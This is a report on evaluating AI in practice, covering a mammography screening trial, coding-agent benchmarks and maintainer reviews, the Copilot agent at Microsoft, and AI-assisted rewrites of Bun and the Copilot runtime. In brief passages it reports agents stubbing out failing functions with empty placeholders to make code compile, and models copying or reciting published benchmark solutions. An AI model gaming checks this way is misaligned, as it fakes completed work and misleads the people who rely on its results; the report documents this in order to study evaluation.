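Radiologists who get used to AI may become worse at noticing what it misses. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included more AI errors than readers would see in ordinary screening. In MASAI, any cancers radiologists overlooked for this reason could have become interval cancers, so the main result already reflects some of the harm.

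The trial doesn't show what might happen over many years. The radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to use AI in a session, so they read without it about half the time and kept in practice. They would lose that practice if their region adopted AI for everyone.

The closest evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began to use AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Other changes could explain the drop, and reading mammograms is a different skill. A screening programme could check for loss of skill by having radiologists regularly read a sample of mammograms without AI. They would still need to read without AI when the software failed, as it did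 for about 0.6% of the AI group.

Experience with AI may also improve detection. Detection was 20% higher with AI at the safety check and 29% higher over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to use the system better, although the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

### Other sites and other procedures

MASAI tested one AI system on one make of mammography machine. Radiologists at a single unit in Malmö, most of them experienced, read all the images. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praises the trial but warns that its results may not apply to other populations, technologies or levels of experience.

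The results also depended on radiologists overruling the AI. They recalled only 39% of the women it placed in the highest-risk 1%, although they had been told to recall all of them except obvious false alarms. A clinic whose radiologists deferred to the AI's score more often might recall many more healthy women.

A software update changes the procedure too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past screening images from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, down from 45.0%. The update therefore agreed with radiologists' findings more often, but was no better at recognising the cancers they had not found. To check future versions, MASAI's researchers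 planned to store the trial's mammograms and run updated software on them. This can show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to them.

Clinics may also be tempted to let the AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. At the safety check, radiologists had found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. Skipping those readings would have cut the AI group's remaining workload by about two thirds and missed six of its 244 cancers. Some people might accept that, but MASAI's result on interval cancers doesn't apply to mammograms cleared by AI alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial.

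Other studies have tried different arrangements. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists couldn't see its results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while in Germany it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither the Danish nor the German study randomly assigned women, and these figures count only cancers found at screening, so they don't show whether either arrangement would pass MASAI's test.

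England is now recruiting for EDITH, a much larger trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) across 30 sites (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). If most of those women take part and the researchers count interval cancers, they should find several times MASAI's 175, enough to test a much stricter margin than 20%.

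## Coding agents: passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

Researchers who test AI on programming usually get a result within minutes by running automatic tests on its code and reporting how often it passes. In an established software project, a change also has to satisfy the maintainers, the people who will look after the code.

### How a bug report becomes a set of hidden tests

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes to it. Users report bugs or ask for features by opening an *issue*. Someone who wants to fix the issue submits a proposed code change, called a *pull request*. The project's *maintainers* read it, then accept it (called *merging*), ask for changes or reject it.

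SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering) appeared in 2023 and turned this process into a test for AI, using issues that people had already fixed in 12 Python projects. Some of the tasks were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. It published these as SWE-bench Verified (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024), which AI companies soon used as a standard measure of progress.

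A task works as follows:

1. The AI agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
2. The agent changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade it.
3. The benchmark runs tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, along with older tests that should still pass.
4. The agent gets credit only if the code passes every test.

Tests cost little to run and apply the same standard to every model, but they cover only part of the original task, which was to write a change that the project would accept. They don't measure whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions. Projects often want new tests so that a fixed bug can't return unnoticed, but the agent doesn't have to write any. It also can't ask the person who reported the bug what they meant, or revise its work after a review.

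The older tests should catch damage to the rest of the project. But Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that the benchmark runs only the tests in files that the original pull request had changed. Other researchers ran the projects' full sets of tests and found that some passing patches had broken something elsewhere. (A patch is the set of edits in a proposed change.)

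SWE-bench Verified also narrows the range of tasks. According to Brand and Denain, an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them within an hour, 87% are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The selection favoured clearly described problems with a testable answer. An agent that scores 75% may not be able to handle three quarters of a company's own issues, because the benchmark uses easier cases and leaves out code quality.

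### METR's study with maintainers

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much the dropped quality matters. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

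The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each pull request. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes but rated them, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections probably reflect differences of opinion about details.

METR used the 68% as a baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50% of the human level. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

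| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, as a share of the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fixes | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| AI agents, average of five models* | about 57% | about 22% | about 33% |

*Estimated from METR's published counts and average gaps.

On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 35 points higher than their unadjusted rates. Maintainers accepted about two in five of the AI patches that passed the tests. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

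For these figures, METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue.

The baseline is the least certain part of the calculation. It rests on only 47 human fixes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which were already part of their projects, and this would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap.

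The adjustment could also overstate the AI's performance, because it assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If maintainers accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, and they accept 34% of a model's patches, then about 41% of its patches are good, rather than the 50% that the adjustment gives.

### Why maintainers rejected code that passed

METR asked the maintainers for the main reason they rejected each patch. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others fixed the issue but broke other code, and some didn't properly fix the issue. The tests had therefore missed some plain errors as well as style problems.

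The reasons also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Maintainers accepted hardly more of Opus 4's work than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, because many of the patches that now passed the tests had poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code, so it was the bigger advance for maintainers even though Opus 4 had brought the larger gain in tasks passed.

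The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the large gap there could come from the project's strict standards or from a strict reviewer.

The difference also affects estimates of how long a task AI can complete. METR calculates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when passing the tests counted as success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers had to accept the patch. These figures are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are short, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

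### How far the result goes

METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a pull request after the maintainers comment on it. If a maintainer objected that a patch duplicated an existing function, an agent could probably fix that in minutes. Better instructions at the start might also have prevented many of the problems.

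The conditions favoured the agents in other ways. The maintainers ignored missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any, and METR removed debugging files the agents had left behind. But the maintainers didn't have the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, so the reviews weren't fully realistic.

The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The study gives little indication of whether the gap between test scores and acceptance will grow or shrink. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time.

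### An earlier study of harder tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 18 longer tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks took maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the human fixes changed more than 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the later study. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged without changes.

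Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar automatic checks. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four mergeable, compared with an average of 42 minutes each for all 15.

The same estimates suggest that the agent's work had some value. Twenty-six minutes is about a third of the time the original fixes took, so a maintainer who started from one of the four passing patches might have saved most of an hour, minus the time to read and understand it. The estimates are rough, though, and come from people who didn't write the original fixes. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and poor documentation might not matter for a script that its author will run once.

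### Why OpenAI set the benchmark aside

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that correct code often fails the tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

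In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another task, the original pull request fixed three bugs and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives a description of only one.

The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. An agent that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. This is compatible with METR's findings, because the flawed tasks lower scores by failing good code, while the problems METR found raise scores by passing unacceptable code on other tasks.

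The second reason is that the projects are public, so models had seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and correctly linked it to a later version of Django. OpenAI also found that models from Google and Anthropic could recite details of some tasks or their solutions. When a model passes because it remembers a published fix, its score includes credit for work that a person did.

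OpenAI recommended switching to Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder benchmark, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

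The human reviewers in that audit put the share at 34%. For 9% of all tasks, the problem they named most often was lax tests that an incomplete fix could pass. The remaining 25% mostly had flaws that should make a task harder to pass, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 80.3%. Either the reviewers were too strict, or models passed some unfair tasks by guessing what the tests required or by finding the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models did copy solutions from the projects' histories, and that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason.

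OpenAI traces the broken tasks to the way people work on open-source projects. Contributors and maintainers often settle what a change should do in a long discussion, so the issue, the merged code and the tests don't always match. Someone who took part could understand all three, but the agent gets only the issue and the old code.

### Benchmarks that grade quality as well

Some newer benchmarks are designed to assess what the hidden tests leave out. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and set the requirements a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any essential requirement, called a blocker, scores zero. Less serious faults, such as awkward style, only lower the score.

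FrontierCode runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a useful test must detect the bug. It also limits which parts of the project the agent may change and uses a language model to judge style and readability against the maintainers' instructions.

One task was to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the program's behaviour couldn't detect a difference. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would be written there. The maintainer marked this as a problem that had to be fixed before the code could be merged.

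Opus 4.8 had the best results when Lu and colleagues introduced FrontierCode in June 2026. It scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but 13.4% on the hardest 50, so scores should be compared only on the same set of tasks.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger changes, more blockers and more requirements that the agent must work out for itself, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request doesn't mention. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) came out in November with 100 tasks, for which engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote new requests so that no published fix existed. The table compares two leading models on these benchmarks and on DeepSWE, which also uses original tasks but grades only whether the code works.

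| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 71–72% | 71–72% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 54.6% | 53.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, average score | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, attempts with full marks | 26.6% | 23.4% |

The lower figures suggest that models with similar scores on tests alone can differ on stricter criteria. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came within a point of the two leaders on DeepSWE, but scored 19.3% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 32.5% on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Because the rows use different tasks, these figures, unlike those in METR's study, don't measure how much working code maintainers would reject.

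A FrontierCode score can be lower than the share of patches that a maintainer would merge, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style. The benchmark defines a patch as mergeable if it clears every blocker. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, so at least that share of its patches must have been mergeable by this definition, on tasks chosen to be difficult.

The definition may also be stricter than maintainers are. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged. Cognition says its checks often found edge cases that the merged code had missed, and in one case a security hole. Some human pull requests that passed review would presumably lose marks under the same rules. Grading a sample of ordinary human pull requests this way would show how many, and would give these scores a baseline like METR's.

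ExpertCrowd-SWE asked its engineers to grade changes as a maintainer would, but the grading mostly checks behaviour. A language model's judgement of quality accounts for less than 1% of the total marks. The grading is stricter about other things maintainers care about. For example, in some tasks an agent scores zero if it edits the project's existing tests.

Its ranking also depends on which attempts count. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and repeated attempts that reached a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 but apparently none by GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 had counted as zero, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 64% and its lead would have almost disappeared. A zero may be too harsh, because an unfinished attempt can earn partial credit, but a user would still have to pay for the attempt and start again.

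Consistency also matters to users. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five attempts on 47 of the 100 tasks, but in all five attempts on only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks and in all five attempts on 15. Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for someone who can run several attempts and recognise the good one, though recognising it requires the kind of review that these benchmarks automate.

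Most of these benchmarks grade one change at a time, but code that is acceptable today can make the next change harder for whoever maintains it. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code and measures how wordy it becomes and how much its structure deteriorates. Quality problems accumulated as the agents went on.

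## Coding agents at work: who reviews and maintains the code

Writing code is only part of a programmer's job. Someone also has to work out what the program should do, review each change, and repair and extend the code for years afterwards. An agent that writes the code leaves most of this other work to people and can add to it, so a company may produce far more code without finishing much more work.

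### What output figures measure

Companies often describe their use of coding agents by lines written, pull requests opened or the share of code that AI wrote. All three are easy to collect, but none measures how much useful work people finished.

The number of lines of code can fall when a program improves. An agent working on Microsoft's .NET, a platform for building and running software, deleted 2,404 lines of obsolete code and added only 316. Another time it found the cause of an obscure bug and fixed it with one line plus tests. An engineer estimated that finding the cause would have taken a person hours, or perhaps a day.

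A pull request counts as opened before anyone has reviewed it. Suppose a team opens 40 a week and has time to review 50, and agents then let it open 80. The number opened has doubled, but unless reviews get shorter, the number merged can rise by at most a quarter, and the review queue will grow by 30 every week.

The share of code written by AI shows who typed the code but not who specified or checked it. In the main .NET project, the agent opened 22% of the pull requests submitted by either Microsoft's staff or the agent. Microsoft acknowledges that this figure overstates the agent's share of the work, because the tasks the agent was given tended to be smaller and better defined.

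### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, which ran the study of whether maintainers would accept AI patches, has also tested whether AI saves developers time. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

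A larger trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers' tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

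Suppose 100 tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10% on 70 of them and by half on the other 30. The true saving is 22%. If developers keep the 30 tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, it finds a saving of only 10%. Narrowing the scope usually makes an AI system look better, but here it would make AI look less useful than it is. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason.

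*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. The paper doesn't present this as a best guess. Agents have also improved considerably since the trial.

The trial also didn't hold quality constant. Some developers said their code, documentation or tests differed depending on whether they could use AI. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Developers recorded only their own time, so the results don't include any extra work for the people who later reviewed or maintained the code.

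METR has since surveyed people about the value of their work as well as its speed. The distinction is sensible because a developer can complete more tasks even if those tasks are less valuable. But METR regards surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence, because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

### Ten months of agent pull requests at Microsoft

Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells its Copilot coding agent, has published detailed figures on the agent's work in dotnet/runtime, the project at the core of .NET. The figures cover pull requests opened between May 2025 and March 2026.

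| Who wrote it | Opened | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open | Merged, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1% |
| Other people | 1,411 | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7% |
| Copilot agent | 878 | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9% |

The agent's merge rate depends on which pull requests are counted. In 56 of the closed ones, the agent had made no change, often because the developer had dropped the task or someone had already fixed the issue. Excluding those 56, maintainers merged 73%. They merged 61% of all the pull requests the agent opened, including the 90 undecided ones.

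Comparing the agent with people is harder, because they did different work. Staff gave the agent tasks they thought it could handle, and it did best at removing old code (84.7% merged) and worst at improving performance (54.5%). On the other hand, starting an agent takes so little effort that a developer may use it only to try out an idea. In one case, the agent changed how the software handled certain search patterns, as requested in an old issue. An engineer noticed that it had also had to change existing tests, realised that the old behaviour was deliberate, and closed both the pull request and the issue. The closed pull request counts as a failure for the agent, although he thought it had saved him several hours of investigation.

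The agent also needed preparation. At first it couldn't download the packages it needed to build the project, so it proposed code it had never run. The team gave it access and wrote instructions for it, then kept revising them for months. The merge rate was 38.1% before these changes began and 69% afterwards. Microsoft credits the preparation rather than better models. But the first figure covers only about 20 pull requests, and over the following months the models improved and staff learned which tasks to assign. Still, no agent could do well in a project it couldn't build, and people had to fix that.

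Developers later reversed 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 other merged changes (0.8%). The similar rates are reassuring, but with only three reversals, the agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.6%. Developers also had less time to find problems in the agent's changes, because it opened 59% of its pull requests in the last three months of the period.

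Counting reversals also misses incomplete work. The agent correctly fixed one bug in how .NET decodes text, but the developer who had reported it later found variations of the same problem and opened another pull request to address them. The agent's change still counts as merged and never reversed.

### The work that reviewers inherit

In January 2026 a Microsoft engineer used his phone to start nine pull requests while travelling to Redmond. He estimated that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so in a few hours he had created roughly 5 to 9 hours of work for his colleagues. A week later three were still open, partly because reviewers hadn't got to them.

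The project eventually merged seven of the nine, and the total time people spent may well have fallen. One of the seven removed 2,404 obsolete lines, which the engineer said would have taken him a couple of hours by hand. But he saved time while his colleagues did much of the remaining work, so a survey of him alone would exaggerate the benefit to the team.

Tests made up 66% of the lines in the agent's merged changes, compared with 50% in a sample of changes by people. Microsoft found that the agent tended to write too many tests, so reviewers often had to remove some. More seriously, it can write a test that treats an existing bug as correct behaviour. If someone later fixes the bug, the test fails and the fix looks like a mistake.

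Microsoft could control how much work arrived because the agent opened a pull request only when someone with maintainer rights asked for one. A volunteer project that accepts proposals from anyone has no such control. A stranger with an agent can produce a proposal in a few minutes that takes an hour to review, and may not be around to answer questions or repair the code a year later. Maintainers can protect the code by rejecting most of these proposals, but they still have to spend time reading them.

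Agents help maintainers by clearing old work. About 20% of the agent's issue-linked pull requests addressed an issue more than two years old. The team had agreed that these problems needed fixing, but nobody had found the time.

### Why people may check too little

Reviewers can also respond to a growing workload by checking less. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that checking less can be rational for a worker even when it harms the employer.

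In their main example, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI gets it right 65% of the time. If the worker leaves the task to the AI, checks its answer and redoes the task after finding an error, the chance of a correct result is:

0.65 + 0.35 × (share of AI errors caught) × 0.75

The worker therefore has to catch at least 38% of the AI's errors just to match the 75% that they would have achieved alone.

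Whether the worker bothers depends on the effort involved and the loss from a mistake. In the example, the worker gains 8 points from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes 3 points of effort, and that the worker is so bad at spotting errors that checking isn't worthwhile. Working by hand is then worth 1.5 points on average, while accepting the AI's work unchecked is worth 3.1.

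The employer has more at stake. It gains 14 points from a correct result and loses 12 from a wrong one, and it bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. The employer's average payoff falls from 6.6 points to 4.9 when the worker stops doing the task by hand. Output per hour would rise, so a manager who tracked only output would see an improvement.

In the same model, workers who are good at finding errors can become more valuable with AI. Huang and colleagues don't measure how often either outcome occurs, but their argument suggests that employers should reward people for finding errors as well as for finishing tasks.

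### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Programmers have long been wary of rewriting a working program from scratch. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls a 2000 essay in which Joel Spolsky called this the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. One reason is that many of the decisions in a program are written down nowhere else. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* argues that the existing code is therefore the most faithful specification of a product.

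That makes a rewrite unusually suitable for AI agents, if they can use the old code as a guide. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner tested this on Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Bun was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

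Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the process:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and turned the result into a written guide.
2. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the files, keeping the structure of the old program.
3. At least two other copies reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself and had instructions to look for reasons it was wrong.
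4. The agents fixed errors until the program compiled and passed Bun's existing tests on every platform.

Sumner supervised throughout and read much of the code himself. When he asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

The port took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. They would have had the same existing code and tests to work from, so the comparison doesn't give Claude undue credit for those. But concluding that AI can create a program like Bun in 11 days would credit it with human work, because people had spent five years deciding what Bun should do.

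The 11 days also exclude the 14 weeks between Sumner merging the code and the release of the finished version, *Bun 1.4* (2026). In that time the team fixed bugs and reviewed security, but it also added new features, so the port itself didn't need all 14 weeks.

### How well the old tests described Bun

Bun's tests were unusually thorough. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks, and they were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could be used on the Rust version. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any of them.

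The port still introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and then broke. The team has fixed them all. In one case, an agent had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests passed, but some real projects were large enough to reach the limit. In another case, a step ran in the version for developers but not in the version for users, because two similar-looking commands work differently in Zig and Rust.

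A test can also fail when the program gets better. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested levels and passed only if Bun returned an error message, because the old version couldn't process such a file. The Rust version used less memory and could read the file, so the test failed.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the port improved Bun. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. When he had both versions prepare the same project for release 2,000 times, the Zig version used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version used 609 MB. He works for the company that sells Claude, but Prisma, an outside company, reports similar improvements. It ran a script that had exposed a memory leak in Bun. The old version passed 900 MB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at roughly 118 MB over 4,096 rounds.

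The Rust version has also had plenty of use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on it since June 2026, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code.

Sumner's figure of 19 regressions dates from early July, about six weeks before the general release, so users may have found more since then. The release announcement lists more than 2,900 fixed issues, but that total can't measure the success of the port because it covers all work since version 1.3.0, including fixes to the old Zig version.

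### GitHub's rewrite of the Copilot runtime

GitHub was more gradual in replacing the software that runs its Copilot agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in AI costs. The team replaced the old code in stages, through 128 pull requests, while continuing to release new versions. The team relied on automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

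Working in stages makes mistakes easier to find, because users try each part before the next one arrives. It also means maintaining temporary code to connect the old and new parts, which is why Sumner decided against a staged approach for Bun.

GitHub promoted its migration of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the migration, but colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the new software to other programs. Leaving out their contributions makes the migration look like less work than it was.

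Jovanović also notes that no person read all 800,000 lines. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one reading would take 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, almost three times as long as the whole project. Reviewers therefore had to rely partly on tests and AI. This was less risky than for a new program, because the team could compare the new code's behaviour with the old code's.

The new software is 3 to 6 times faster in GitHub's benchmarks, and 6 to 21 times faster in a mode that developers have to switch on. The benchmarks don't measure how many new bugs it has or how easy the code will be to maintain.

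### Whether AI should do the reviewing

If agents write more code than people can read, AI will have to do at least some of the reviewing. It already does at Microsoft, where every pull request to dotnet/runtime automatically gets comments from an AI reviewer. Microsoft still wants experienced people to check the changes, and hopes AI can direct them to the parts that matter most.

In an interview summarised in Chinese in 龙's *Codex主管Tibo*, Tibo Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex coding agent, says that AI models are already better than people at reviewing code for correctness and security. OpenAI scans every pull request and automatically blocks any in which the scan finds a security problem.

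Sottiaux has a product to sell, but the claim isn't far-fetched. During the Bun port, an AI reviewer noticed that one change would free the same memory twice, although the code compiled and looked plausible. The AI reviewers missed the 19 regressions, but people reading a million lines would have missed some bugs too. A company could test the claim by randomly assigning changes to AI review with or without a human reviewer and counting the faults that users later find.

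Sottiaux argues that people should still discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making, ideally before anyone writes the code. The .NET issue about search patterns supports him, because the agent had correctly implemented a change that nobody should have made. But the engineer understood this only after he saw which tests the agent had altered, so some discussions of purpose can't take place until there is code to look at.

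Standards for the code itself may also change. Sottiaux thinks that once people agree on what a component must do and which rules it must obey, they needn't worry much about the code inside it. Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* describes a rewrite at the internet company Cloudflare in which the convenience of AI agents sometimes took priority over that of human developers.

Many style rules exist to help people read each other's code, so dropping them is reasonable where agents will do the maintenance. A project may lose little by doing so if agents can still change the code safely. The danger is that an agent will eventually fail to fix something, and the person who has to step in will find the code very hard to understand. Sumner avoided this when porting Bun from Zig to Rust by having Claude follow the old program so closely that, in his view, anyone who understood the Zig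 code can understand the Rust version.

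## How to evaluate a deployment that changes the task

The evaluation has to start before the deployment, because once an organisation has installed an AI system and moved its staff elsewhere, it may be unable to work out how good the old service was. Bun's developers could check their AI-written port against the old program's tests, but few services have such a thorough record of what they are supposed to do.

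Suppose a company plans to have a support bot talk to every customer first and pass some of them on to its human agents. The company could evaluate the change in seven steps.

### Step 1: describe the original task

The company first decides what it wants to find out, for example whether customers will be as likely as before to get their problems solved. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting from the claim or decision because evaluators often start from whatever data they have and read too much into it.

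The company then writes down who contacts it and why, what counts as a solved problem, which other qualities matter and who does each part of the work. Without this description, nobody can tell later whether the bot made the service worse at something or the service had always been bad at it.

Manuals contain only some of this information. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, suggest that evaluators also interview managers, users and the people the system will affect, because documents rarely mention informal workarounds or time pressure. The evaluators then decide how to measure the concerns that people raise. In the paper's example, a rail operator wants software to rank job applicants, and one concern is "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?"

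Holmes and colleagues also want evaluators to write down how a system might produce its effects. For example, a ranking may influence recruiters simply because they read the top applications first, and an accuracy test on the software alone wouldn't reveal this. The paper uses the rail operator only as an illustration, so it doesn't establish that the method improves decisions.

### Step 2: keep a dated log of changes

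A change log records every change to the task or its measures, with a date and a reason. One entry might record that the bot stopped accepting billing disputes on 3 March. Another might record that, from 10 March, a chat counted as solved after 24 hours of silence instead of 72. If the share of solved chats jumps on 10 March, anyone who reads the log can see a likely cause. The log should also include updates to the AI model, since a vendor can change the bot's behaviour without any action by the company.

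When a company changes a measure, it should apply the old and new versions to the same chats for a few weeks. If the old version gives 70% and the new one gives 76%, six points of any later improvement over the old figure come from the change in the measure.

### Step 3: count everyone who arrived

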